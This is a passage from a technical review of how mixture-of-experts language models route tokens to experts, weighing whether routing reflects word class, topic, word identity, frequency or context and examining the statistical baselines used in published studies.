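At the first layer, a score of 0.83 means the two tokens share about seven of their eight experts. Word identity matters less in the middle layers, where different tokens also overlap more. All the programs do the same job, so the overlap for the same word would probably be lower in more varied texts. Wang and colleagues saw a similar change with depth in gpt-oss-20b. When they put "apple" in an everyday sentence and in program code, the experts were largely the same at the first layer and increasingly different in later layers.

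*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) reports that when a model is about to produce a particular token, such as the marker that ends its reply, the experts in use still differ between one mathematics problem and another. The predicted token was the same in each case, but the token the model had just read could vary, so some of the difference may still come from word identity.

The arbitrary router is therefore too simple to describe the middle of a model, but it describes the first layers well. A routing pattern is evidence of grouping by word class only if arbitrarily assigning one path to each word would not have produced it.

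### When topic looks like grammar

Kinds of text differ in their mix of word classes, and this alone can make a router look grammatical. Take 10,000 tokens of program code, of which 40 percent are punctuation, and 10,000 tokens of prose, of which 10 percent are. Suppose that one expert receives half of the code and a tenth of the prose, and that word class makes no difference to it:

| Tokens | In code | In prose | Sent to the expert | Share |
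|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 + 100 = 2,100 | 42% |
| Everything else | 6,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 + 900 = 3,900 | 26% |

Anyone who counted only word classes would conclude that this expert prefers punctuation. In fact it prefers code, and code contains more punctuation.

The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose another expert receives half of all punctuation and a tenth of everything else, whatever the text is about. It gets 2,000 punctuation marks and 600 other tokens from the code, or 26 percent of the code tokens. It gets 500 punctuation marks and 900 other tokens from the prose, or 14 percent of the prose tokens. A researcher who compared only topics would call it a code expert.

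Comparing punctuation with everything else within each kind of text can show which description is right, but the totals cannot. The code expert takes 50 percent of the punctuation and 50 percent of everything else in code, and 10 percent of each in prose. The punctuation expert takes 50 percent of the punctuation and 10 percent of everything else in both kinds of text. Real experts may respond to topic and class together, as the labels for OLMoE's experts suggest.

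### Holding a third variable fixed

Conditional mutual information puts this kind of comparison into one number. It measures how much a token's expert or path E reduces the uncertainty about its word class C for someone who already knows a third variable Z:

I(C; E | Z) = H(C | Z) − H(C | Z, E)

The first term is the uncertainty about the class, in bits, when we know only Z. The second is what remains when we know the path as well. If Z is the topic, the result is what the path tells us about word class beyond what the topic had already told us. For the two experts above, with E recording only whether the expert received the token, the values are:

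| Information in bits | Code expert | Punctuation expert |
|---|---|---|
| About word class | 0.016 | 0.120 |
| About word class, topic known | 0 | 0.104 |
| About topic | 0.147 | 0.016 |
| About topic, word class known | 0.131 | 0 |

Associations that fall to zero when a variable is held fixed are misleading. Holding a variable fixed can also reveal a pattern that the totals hide. An expert that received nouns in code and verbs in prose might get equal shares of both classes overall, and its routing would seem unrelated to grammar until someone looked at code and prose separately.

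Z can also be the word itself. The quantity is then an average over all words w, each counted by how often it occurs:

I(C; E | W) = Σ p(w) · [ H(C | w) − H(C | w, E) ]

For the arbitrary router, every bracket is zero because each word always takes the same path. Once we know the word, knowing the path adds no information about any of its occurrences.

Words that have only one tag also contribute zero, whatever the router does. If "hesitantly" is always an adverb, H(C | w) is already zero, so the path has no uncertainty to remove. Such words make up 33 and 45 percent of running text in Jurafsky and Martin's two text collections. Words with one dominant tag contribute very little. If a word is a noun 98 percent of the time and a verb otherwise, even a router that separated the two uses perfectly would add only 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for a word split evenly between the two.

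Low conditional information therefore doesn't show that routing is unrelated to word class. If every word in a language had exactly one class, a router could send all nouns to expert 1 and all verbs to expert 2, and the conditional information would still be zero, as it is for the arbitrary router. Conditioning on the word removes the evidence of pooling (different words of one class sharing experts) and leaves only the evidence that one word takes different paths in different roles.

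#### Adding the path to the word

One can estimate what a path adds by comparing two probes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, trained one probe on a word's context-free vector and another on that vector joined to the hidden state. The difference between the two probes' scores estimates what the hidden state adds. The more common method scores the hidden state alone and subtracts the score of the word alone. If a hidden state recorded only the unusual uses of words, it would do badly alone and the subtraction would give a negative result, even though the hidden state would be very useful when added to the word.

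The choice of method changed their results. For ELMo, simple subtraction gave a gain of 0.20 bits about word class at the first layer that uses context and 0.16 at the second. When the probe was also given the word, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20. The apparent loss with depth shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of it was a loss of information about the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected two years earlier.

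The same approach would suit expert paths. Even if they predict tags less well than a dictionary, they could contain information the dictionary lacks, such as whether "drink" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. To find out, one could train a classifier on the word and the path together and check whether it is more accurate than one trained on the word alone. Antoine and colleagues report only the separate scores.

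#### Rare paths inflate the estimate

Estimates of mutual information from a limited sample tend to be too high, and using complete paths makes the problem severe. Suppose a text contains "drink" ten times, five as a noun and five as a verb, and each occurrence takes a different path. Within this sample, the path identifies the occurrence and therefore its tag, so the calculation gives a full bit of information even if the paths were random. Gu and colleagues found that most tokens in their ordinary model took a unique path, so this would be the normal case.

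Shuffling the expert choices reveals the error. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a calculation for groups of words with similar meanings. It randomly shuffles the expert choices within each layer and subtracts the average shuffled score from the original score. Each expert keeps its total number of tokens, so unequal load cannot produce a difference. Shuffling only among the occurrences of a single word would hold the word constant as well. In the "drink" example, the shuffled data would also give one bit, so the difference would be zero. Comparing one layer at a time, or testing a classifier on occurrences it has not seen, avoids much of the problem.

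### Tests that rule out simpler routers

Each of the simpler explanations predicts that a certain comparison will show no effect of word class.

**Held-out words.** To test for pooling, researchers can train a classifier on the paths of some words and test it on words that were absent from the training data. If paths were arbitrary, the classifier would have to guess, because the path of "river" would be unrelated to the path of "table". If it does better than guessing, different words of the same class have similar paths. All forms and pieces of a word have to be on the same side of the split, or the classifier could learn from "humanity" how to tag "humanities". Scores should give each word equal weight, so that a few common words do not decide the result.

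This test suits open classes best. English has so few coordinating conjunctions that leaving out "and" removes most of the class. A good score also doesn't show why the words have similar paths, since many nouns share endings and words of one class often have related meanings.

**Words with two classes.** Comparing "drink" as a noun with "drink" as a verb keeps spelling and overall frequency the same. The arbitrary router would send both to the same experts, so any consistent difference must come from the context. But context can change a path without changing the word class. The colons that Ye and colleagues traced took different paths in Python code and in times of day. Two uses of "drink" as a noun may differ just as much, so researchers need to show that paths differ more between the classes than within them. The evidence would be stronger if a classifier trained on "drink" and "walk"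 could also separate the noun and verb uses of "book".

In a model that reads from left to right, the clue must also come before the word. If a text begins with "Drink", the hidden state at that word is the same whether the text continues with "is expensive here" or "this slowly", so no router could send the two uses to different experts.

Comparing word classes within code alone, or within prose alone, removes the effect of mixing texts with different amounts of punctuation, but only to the extent that the topic labels are accurate. A file labeled as code often contains comments in ordinary English, which have much less punctuation than the code around them, so an expert that favored code over comments would still seem to favor punctuation.

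Topic and word identity are hard to control for at the same time. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports an attempt with nine kinds of text, each divided into two samples. Only 6 to 11 vocabulary entries occurred in all 18 samples, and they made up 9 to 16 percent of the text. These entries still activated different neurons inside the experts depending on the kind of text, so vocabulary could not explain the whole effect of topic. But entries that occur in every sample are bound to be very common, and comparing only those would tell us almost nothing about nouns or verbs.

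The next table lists whether each comparison would show an apparent effect of word class if the router responded to one thing only.

| The router responds only to | Held-out words | Words with two classes | Within one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity, by arbitrary paths | No | No | Yes |
| Topic | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| The preceding word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word class | Yes | Yes | Yes |

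Topic can affect the first two comparisons when they mix different kinds of text. "Return", for example, is often a noun in tax guides and a verb in programming manuals, so a router that separated those topics would also tend to separate the noun uses from the verb uses.

A router that responds only to the preceding word would pass every test. Roller and colleagues built one, which is the last entry in their table of perplexities. Such a router would send "drink" to one expert after "the" and usually to another after "to". It would send an unfamiliar noun after "the" to the same expert as any other noun in that position. Its choices would match word classes fairly well in any kind of text, although it has no information about the word it is routing. To rule out this kind of router, researchers need pairs like "addicted to drink" and "about to drink", where the preceding word is the same but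 the class of "drink" differs.

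## Controlled comparisons of grammar, word identity, frequency and context

Few researchers have held word identity, frequency or context fixed and checked whether routing still follows grammar. Frequency is the easiest to control, because researchers can compare function words with content words that are about as common.

### Words of equal frequency

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made this comparison in small models of 76 to 84 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. The models have an unusual design, with 1,024 tiny experts in each of the eight layers. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the experts closest to each token's direction.

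They sorted tokens into function words (24.7 percent of the text), the 50 most frequent content words, such as "time" and "city" (2.5 percent), and rarer content words (38.4 percent). The 50 common content words should lie near the function words if routing depends on frequency, and near the other content words if it depends on grammar.

To measure this, Ternovtsii and Bilak used the silhouette score. For one token it is:

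silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the token's average distance to the other tokens in its group, and b is its average distance to the tokens in the other group. A token that is 0.6 from its own group and 0.8 from the other scores 0.25. A score of 0 means no separation, and 1 means tight groups that are far apart.

Grouping the tokens into function and content words gave higher scores than grouping them into frequent and rare words at all eight layers, and the gap tended to grow with depth. Grammar scored higher even at the first layer, although the paper's abstract describes early layers as separating tokens by frequency. The result depends heavily on the 50 common content words. In a second test, Ternovtsii and Bilak paired 15 function words with 15 content words whose frequencies differed by less than a factor of two. The two groups still separated at every layer, with scores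 between 0.18 and 0.46.

Frequency therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least in these models, but word identity could still contribute. A router that gave each word an arbitrary place in the space, with all words equally far apart, could still score above zero. If the 15 words in each group were equally common, one fifteenth of a token's own group would be the same word at distance zero. That would make a slightly smaller than b and give a score of about 0.07 without any grammar. The score would be higher if one or two words dominated their group. The measured scores are probably too high for this to explain them fully, but the significance test doesn't settle this, because an arbitrary router would also beat shuffled labels unless the shuffling kept all occurrences of a word together.

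The test also covers only two broad groups, not the full set of word classes. Ternovtsii and Bilak found 77 experts in the first layer that strongly favored function words, and the most extreme received almost nothing else. One of the 77 receives "both" and "each" along with "were" and "are". Ternovtsii and Bilak see this as grouping by syntactic role, since "both" and "each" are much rarer than "were" and "are". But "each" is a determiner and "are" is usually an auxiliary, so this expert handles words from two classes.

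### A router that never learned

Another way to control for simpler explanations is to compare a trained router with one that cannot have learned any grammar. Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) made this comparison in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. Their model has 86.4 million parameters and eight layers, four of which contain eight experts each. They trained it first on English and then on a growing share of German.

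They tested the model on 12,000 sentences, with one marked word in each. The words belonged to three equally common categories:

- "Lexical" words were mostly irregular forms that a speaker has to memorize, such as "became".
- "Grammatical" words were regular past-tense verbs and auxiliaries that agree with their subject.
- "Syntactic" words were mainly subordinating conjunctions.

These are not word classes. "Became" and "walked" are both verbs but fall into different categories.

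Gopinath and colleagues calculated the mutual information between category and expert, using natural logarithms. With three equally common categories, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10. The trained router's highest value was 0.1148, at layer 5, about a tenth of the maximum. The table compares this value with two controls at the same layer.

| Router | Both languages | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
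| Trained | 0.1148 | 0.1025 | 0.1444 |
| Frozen at its starting weights | 0.0274 | 0.0647 | 0.0140 |
| Random choice for each token | 0.0018 | 0.0029 | 0.0057 |

Shuffling the category labels gave about 0.0003. A router that responded only to spelling would beat both that figure and the random router, because shuffling removes the link between a token and its category, and the random router removes the link between a token and its experts.

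The frozen router is a much better baseline. It keeps its random starting weights while the rest of the model trains. It has learned nothing about the categories, but it still sends similar hidden states to similar experts, for the reasons given in the previous section. Its score shows how much separation can come from the hidden states without any training of the router. That score is about a quarter of the trained router's for the two languages together and 63 percent of it for English alone.

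Even this baseline may be too low. Gopinath and colleagues used the router's probabilities for all eight experts, not its final choices. A router's starting weights are often small, and small weights give every expert nearly the same probability. The mutual information will then be low even if the router's top choice differs consistently between categories. Comparing top choices would have avoided this problem.

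The test also doesn't control for word identity, because it used few different words. The English lists include 17 auxiliaries, 21 subordinating conjunctions, 30 irregular plurals and 46 irregular verbs. If each category had 20 equally common words, and each word always went to one randomly chosen expert, the mutual information would average about 0.13, because some experts would by chance get more words from one category than from another. Longer lists would lower this average, perhaps by half for the English words here. The comparison is rough, since the real router spreads each word's probability over several experts, but it shows that 0.1148 is not large for so few words. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated category from token identity, frequency and part of speech.

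They checked frequency by comparing irregular with regular forms within three frequency bands. Mutual information was 0.015 for frequent words, 0.021 for medium ones and 0.226 for rare ones, so the most common words don't account for the effect. However, small samples inflate mutual information estimates, and rare words are likely to have the smallest samples.

#### The same training, a different random start

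The results also changed when Gopinath and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, the number that determines the model's starting weights and other random choices. They did this for the model above and for a second one that saw English and German mixed from the beginning. These are the values at layer 5:

| Training | Seed | English words | German words | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
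| English first | 42 | 0.103 | 0.144 | 0.115 |
| English first | 50 | 0.148 | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| Mixed | 42 | 0.646 | 0.112 | 0.260 |
| Mixed | 50 | 0.078 | 0.213 | 0.113 |

In the mixed model, the English value was 59 percent of the maximum with one seed and 7 percent with the other. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that training on mixed text concentrates specialization in one language, and that which language depends on chance. Two seeds are too few to establish this as a rule, but they do show that a single run can be misleading. The frozen router's scores seem to come from one run, so the gap between 0.0274 and 0.1148 is uncertain too. Developers rarely train a large model twice from different seeds, so it is hard to know how much of the routing in a model like Mixtral is due to chance.

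### Whether a word keeps its experts

*OpenMoE* (2024), a report on a family of open models with 32 experts per layer, makes the opposite claim, that routers ignore context and just recognize tokens. In its plots of how often individual tokens went to each expert, "ed" and "an" each went mostly to a few experts, even though "ed" is the ending of many different words. The report calls this "context-independent specialization". In its lists of each expert's most common tokens, one expert has "can", "will" and "would", and another has "have", "has" and "had", so tokens with similar functions sometimes shared an expert.

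The plots add up all occurrences of a token, so they cannot show that context has no effect. If "ed" went to two experts equally often, the plot would look the same whether the router chose between them arbitrarily or sent the "ed" in past-tense verbs to one and the "ed" in adjectives like "red" to the other. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing individual occurrences.

Hayashi and colleagues made such comparisons in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They object that *OpenMoE* shows only one layer. In their data, the same token kept most of its experts at the first layer but fewer in the middle of the model. The choice of layer may not explain the disagreement, since *OpenMoE* reports no significant differences between layers.

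Hayashi and colleagues also took pairs of C programs that were identical up to some point and then diverged. They measured the overlap between the experts used at the same step in both programs, on the same scale as before, where random choices score 0.016.

| | Just after the split | After 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same token in both programs | 0.578 | 0.294 |
| Different tokens | 0.257 | 0.086 |

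For the same token, the overlap fell by about half as the preceding text became less similar. This is good evidence that context affects routing, though there were only 20 pairs, all from one prompt. The later overlap figure is also based on fewer tokens, and possibly on different kinds, because the programs had the same token at 20 percent of steps just after the split but at only 2 percent later.

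Hayashi and colleagues also broke the results down by type of token, the closest equivalent in code to a word class. When two different tokens filled matching places in equivalent programs, their expert overlap was 0.193 for names of variables or functions and 0.152 for punctuation. Routers concentrate punctuation more than any other class in English text, but in this comparison different punctuation tokens shared fewer experts than different names did. This suggests that much of the concentration in English comes from a few very common marks.

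Wang and colleagues found that "apple" went to increasingly different experts in an everyday sentence and in program code, and they found a similar pattern for a six-token phrase in everyday and medical text. They suspect that *OpenMoE* found no effect of context because its models had too little training. *OpenMoE*'s own results are some evidence against this explanation. The experts for "ed" and "an" barely changed between checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), even after the developers cut the share of code in the training text from 52 to 20 percent and switched to a different training task.

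*OpenMoE* suggests another explanation. Its plots showed the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, whose developers may have built it from an already trained model without experts. Hidden states in such a model would already contain a good deal of context when the routers began to learn. Nobody has tested either explanation by training models that differ only in the proposed cause.

*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* measures how context affects the routes a model uses for the same token. For a Qwen model, it compares routes at the marker that ends a reply, across ten mathematics problems. Fewer than 5 percent of the most similar routes came from a different problem. For gpt-oss, it compares routes at the marker that opens the final answer, across low, medium and high settings for how long the model should reason. Fewer than 1 percent of the most similar routes came from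 a different setting.

The gpt-oss marker is a better control than the end of a reply because it consists of three tokens in a fixed order. When the model predicts the second and third, the token it has just read is also the same every time. The rest of the preceding text can still differ, including the problem, the reasoning and the setting itself, but none of these is a difference in word class.

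### The same word with different meanings

In *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024) studied how Switch Transformers route words whose meaning changes with context. These Google models have the same encoder-decoder design as ST-MoE. The researchers checked whether pairs of words that people had rated as more similar also had more similar router probabilities.

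In the encoder, the correlation with human ratings averaged 0.28 for words presented alone and 0.38 for words presented in sentences. In the decoder, context raised the average only from 0.21 to 0.23, but the effect varied widely between models. Context lowered the decoder's correlation from 0.30 to 0.15 with 32 experts per layer and raised it from 0.28 to 0.38 with 64. Most pairs in the test consist of two different words, so the test mainly measures whether similar words share experts.

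To compare uses of the same word, Arnold and colleagues used Word-in-Context (WiC), a collection of sentence pairs that share a word, with either the same meaning or two different ones. Routing was more similar when the meaning was the same. The effect was largest in the middle layers of the encoder and considerably smaller in the decoder. The similarity scores for same-meaning and different-meaning pairs overlapped, so some words took similar routes despite having different meanings.

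An encoder can use the words on both sides, which may be why context affects it more. Nearly all current language models are decoders, but *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) reports a similar result for newer models. On the same sentence pairs, every model in the study shared fewer experts between the two sentences when the meanings differed. The difference was again greater in the middle layers, and it seemed to grow with model size.

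Ternovtsii and Bilak give a single example, "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and report that 86 percent of the experts differed. Their router picks four experts at a time, so this means that three of the four changed, because two sets of four that share one expert overlap by one in seven, or 14 percent. They do not report how many experts change between two sentences about rivers, so we cannot tell how much of the difference is due to meaning.

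All these comparisons keep the word class the same. "Bank" is a noun in both phrases, and WiC pairs nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs. The comparisons show that a router can respond to something beyond the word itself, but that could be the meaning, the topic or just the neighboring words, because all three differ between "river bank" and "central bank".

### Position in the text

Routing may also depend on a token's position in the text. Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, trained a classifier about as simple as a router on the vectors entering OLMoE's first expert layer. The classifier identified which half of a 256-token text a token came from with 91.7 percent accuracy. It identified the exact position only 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent by chance, and could not distinguish odd positions from even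 ones.

The classifier read the same vectors as the router, so this shows what information was available to the router, not how the router used it. Ye and colleagues found that position was easier to read from the part of the hidden state that does not affect the router in all six of their models, especially in the middle layers. Bershatsky and Oseledets also observed that neighboring tokens use the same experts more often than chance, and *OpenMoE* reports something similar. But neighboring tokens share a topic and most of their context, so position may not be the cause.

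A token's rough position is unlikely to produce apparent word classes, since nouns and verbs occur throughout a text. The first token is an exception because its hidden state is often unusual whatever the word is, and English sentences often begin with a determiner or a pronoun. Antoine and colleagues' sample had about 23 tokens per sentence, so if they ran each sentence separately, about 4 percent of their tokens were first tokens. Leaving out the first token of each text removes this problem.

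### What pushes a token toward an expert

Instead of comparing contexts, one can split a routing decision into the contributions of different parts of the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, did this for OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. The method works because the hidden state is a running sum and the router only takes weighted sums of it. Leaving aside a rescaling that is the same for every part, the score of expert n is:

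score = wₙ·x₀ + Σ wₙ·(attention outputs) + Σ wₙ·(outputs of earlier expert layers)

Here wₙ is the expert's row in the router's table of weights, and x₀ is the token's starting vector. Here is an invented case with three experts:

| Contribution from | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.19 |
| Attention | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
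| Earlier experts | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Total score | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | |

Attention adds the most to the scores but does not affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to each expert's score. The starting vector favors expert 1, but the contributions of earlier experts give expert 2 the highest score. Li and colleagues therefore measure a part's influence by how much its contributions vary across experts, using the variance. This measure does not account for cases where two parts cancel each other out.

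In OLMoE, the starting vector strongly influenced the first two layers, but its influence then fell rapidly. After the first few layers, the outputs of earlier experts usually mattered most. This fits the finding that the same token keeps most of its experts at the first layer but fewer at later layers. Word identity can still matter in later layers, because early experts also respond to the word and their outputs can carry that information forward.

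Agreement between layers along a path is weaker evidence than it seems, because expert choices at different layers are not independent. Li and colleagues found that one expert in an early layer of OLMoE controls whether the model uses a particular expert three layers later. If determiners often go to the first expert, they may also go to the second without the later router itself responding to determiners.

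Li and colleagues also drew a t-SNE map of the contributions from starting vectors and colored it by word class. Most function words formed separate clusters, while content words were mixed together, much as in Ferrando and Voita's map of a model without experts. They conclude that a token's part of speech influences its contribution to routing. But a token's starting vector is the same in every sentence, so its contribution to the routing score can't reflect the word's role in a particular sentence. As in the earlier map, the clusters could also be groups of identical tokens.

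They suggest that content words may be mixed together because a word like "drink" can be a noun or a verb, but they did not test this. Their method would suit this test well, because the starting vector makes the same contribution for both uses, apart from the rescaling. Any other difference between the scores must come from attention or earlier experts, and the method could show at which layer it appears.

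### The missing noun and verb test

No published study appears to have compared the expert paths a word takes when it is used as a noun and when it is used as a verb. Ye and colleagues came closest when they traced colons. The token stayed the same while its function changed, but the kind of text changed too.

The closest test of nouns and verbs uses hidden states. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) describes a set of 78 word forms, such as "walk", that each occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. The study treats "walk" and "walking" as separate items. If it combined them, and "walking" were more often a noun, a classifier could partly separate nouns from verbs by recognizing the form. A small version of this problem remains, because the study counts "Walk" at the start of a sentence as the same item as "walk", though many models have separate vocabulary entries for the two.

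Researchers could run the same kind of word list through a mixture-of-experts model. Ten uses of a word as a noun and ten as a verb give 90 same-class pairs and 100 mixed pairs. If routing depends on word class, the same-class pairs should share more experts than the mixed pairs at some layer. The difference should remain when the comparison is limited to pairs with the same preceding word and from the same kind of text. Testing this would take many more than ten examples of each use.

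## Observing topic in the same paths

Limiting a comparison to one kind of text matters only if routers respond to topic. Mixtral provides the best-known evidence that they do not. In January 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested whether some of its experts had specialized in subjects such as mathematics or biology. They ran the model on eight kinds of text from the Pile, a large collection from many sources, and counted the tokens that each of the eight experts received at the first layer, a middle layer and the last. To their surprise, the experts' shares were very similar for scientific papers from ArXiv, abstracts of biomedical articles and philosophy papers. The shares differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems.

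They concluded that the router shows "some structured syntactic behavior". Their direct evidence was a few text samples with each token colored by its first-choice expert. Indentation in program code always went to the same experts, particularly at the first and last layers, and "self" in Python or "Question" in English often went through a single expert. They did not tag the words or count word classes. Each of the three examples involves the same characters repeating, so a router that only recognized vocabulary entries would produce the same patterns.

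### What equal shares leave open

An expert's share is an average over all the tokens in a kind of text, so very different routers can produce the same share. For example, an expert might receive an eighth of the tokens in both biology and philosophy, but mostly names of diseases in biology and mostly verbs in philosophy. Its shares would be equal even though the tokens it receives depend on the topic.

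A router that ignores both topic and grammar would also give nearly equal shares. Take an arbitrary router that assigns each vocabulary entry to one of eight experts at random. An expert's share can then differ between two kinds of text only because some entries are more common in one of them. With f and g for an entry's frequency in the two texts, the typical difference is:

√( ⅛ · ⅞ · Σ (f − g)² ), over all vocabulary entries

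If five entries differ by one percentage point each and the rest hardly at all, the shares differ by about 0.7 points, which is easy to miss on a bar chart. Generated mathematics problems use a narrow range of words and symbols, so a single entry might be ten points more common there, which would raise the typical difference to 3.3 points. The arbitrary router would therefore reproduce both the equal shares and the one exception. Jiang and colleagues also attribute the exception to this narrow language. They saw it most clearly at the first and last layers, where hidden states are closest to the tokens the model reads and predicts.

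Their texts included code from GitHub, which has much more punctuation than prose. Antoine and colleagues later found that punctuation was the most concentrated class in Mixtral, as in their other five models. If routing follows grammar, the experts that receive most of the punctuation should be busier in code. The earlier study did not report this, though the difference may have been too small to notice.

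Jiang and colleagues also found that, at the middle layer, two neighboring tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent at the first layer and 12.5 percent for random choices. Grammar explains this poorly because neighboring words often belong to different classes, as in "the cat". Shared context or topic is a likelier cause. Uneven use of the experts could also explain a little of the repetition. If one expert were the first choice for 30 percent of tokens and the other seven for 10 percent each, neighbors would match 16 percent of the time by chance.

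### Topic and vocabulary in OLMoE

OLMoE divides each layer into 64 experts instead of eight, and topic is easier to see in its routing. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compares OLMoE and five other models on nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appear as ordinary text and as multiple-choice questions, and the ninth group is code. The researchers used half of the documents to find experts with unusually many neurons important to only one group. They then counted how often the router chose those experts on the other half.

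| Model | Experts picked for a group (%) | Their share of that group's routing (%) | Their share of other groups' routing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2 | 40.1 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1 | 35.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4 | 32.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6 | 30.8 | 11.7 |
| OLMoE | 17.5 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23.3 | 26.5 | 22.9 |

In OLMoE, about a sixth of the experts handle 30 percent of the routing for their own group. They also handle nearly a sixth of the routing for everything else, so they are not reserved for that group. In Qwen1.5-MoE the preference is under four percentage points, and Jiang and colleagues could have overlooked a difference of about that size.

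These groups differ in vocabulary as well as topic. Chinese text and Python code have few tokens in common, so a router that knew only the tokens would show preferences of this kind. Lasy and colleagues measured how far the token alone determines routing. For each expert, they predicted whether the router would select it, first from the current token, then from the current and previous tokens, and finally from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The scores are F1, averaged over experts:

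| Prediction from | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.740 | 0.730 |

Both models select an eighth of their experts, so predicting "selected" every time would score 0.22. The token alone therefore predicts routing well in OLMoE but poorly in the middle of gpt-oss-20b. It predicted routing better in other layers of that model, scoring 0.472 at layer 4 and 0.369 at layer 20. The latents add information from the context, but that information could be topic, grammar or anything else that attention has brought in.

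OLMoE's preference for certain kinds of text may therefore be partly a preference for certain words.

### Experts with several unrelated roles

Lasy and colleagues argue that Jiang and colleagues' search for subject experts and later attempts to give each expert one label rest on the wrong assumption that each expert specializes in a single domain. Text contains far more narrow subjects and constructions, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. If each expert specialized in a single domain, its micro-domains should resemble one another, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures do. Under what Lasy and colleagues call superposed specialization, an expert handles micro-domains that have little in common.

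They give two reasons to expect such mixtures. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert's weights without interfering much. Load balancing can also push the router to spread a single subject over many experts, depending on how much text the balancing covers at a time, as the next section explains.

To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder latents to stand for micro-domains. They first calculated how close each expert was to selection:

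margin = the expert's score − the score it has to beat

They estimated how much each active latent added to this margin, then ranked the latents by how much more they added on tokens that the router sent to the expert than on other tokens. They assigned each latent to at most one expert. A language model described the top 20 latents for every expert, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

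Each expert's 20 latents fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. If each expert had a single domain, its latents would all fall into one group. If they were a random selection, they would cover about 50 · (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6 of the 50 groups. Experts therefore tend to cover many subjects, but fewer than a random selection would.

The chance figure assumes groups of equal size. If five of the 50 groups contained half of the latents, a random selection would cover only about 13.4 groups, and the experts would look closer to random. Shuffling the real latents among the experts would give a better baseline.

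A bigger limitation concerns word classes. The clustering program compared the meanings of descriptions, and a description can mention both a grammatical role and a subject. If one latent responded to commas in lists of medicines and another to commas between the arguments of a function, the program could put the first with medicine and the second with programming. An expert that received every comma would then appear to have unrelated roles. Lasy and colleagues give "medical conditions" and "electronic components" as an example of an unrelated pair in one expert, but both consist mostly of nouns. The result is good evidence against experts that specialize in single subjects, but much weaker evidence against experts that specialize in single word classes.

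Their second test used descriptions of whole experts. A language model wrote each description from examples of 45 latents, and another model used it to judge whether the expert was active in new passages. Only 15 percent of the passages were positive examples, so judging the expert active in every passage would score 0.26.

| Description of the expert | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of its 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
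| Single label by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Description based on 45 latents | 0.492 | 0.602 |

In OLMoE, the single labels did worse than a list of tokens, and 19 percent of them scored zero because they were too narrow. Herbst and colleagues' higher scores came from an easier test, in which half of the snippets were positive. Longer descriptions have an advantage because they can cover more cases. Still, the new descriptions scored higher than a summary of the expert's common token pairs on both precision and recall, so accepting more passages doesn't fully explain their better results.

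Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, with about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each part, they calculated:

preference = share of the expert's tokens from that part / share of all tokens from that part

A value of 1 means that the expert receives tokens from this part of the Pile at the ordinary rate. At an early, a middle and a late layer, most values were close to 1 or somewhat below, but some experts had strong peaks for GitHub or ArXiv. Each expert's values must average 1 when weighted by the size of the parts, so an expert that falls below 1 for some parts must exceed it for others. The distribution rules out a layer in which every part of the Pile has its own experts, but it is compatible with moderate preferences like those in OLMoE.

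### What a "punctuation expert" does

If experts have several roles, "the punctuation expert" can mean either that an expert receives most of the punctuation or that most of what it receives is punctuation. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 84.5 percent of the punctuation. Punctuation made up 9.7 percent of the tokens, so the punctuation sent to these two experts accounted for 8.2 percent of all routing in the layer. If the load was even, the two experts together handled 12.5 percent of all routing, so about a third of what they received was something else. At the average concentration across all layers, 64.2 percent, other tokens would make up about half of what they received.

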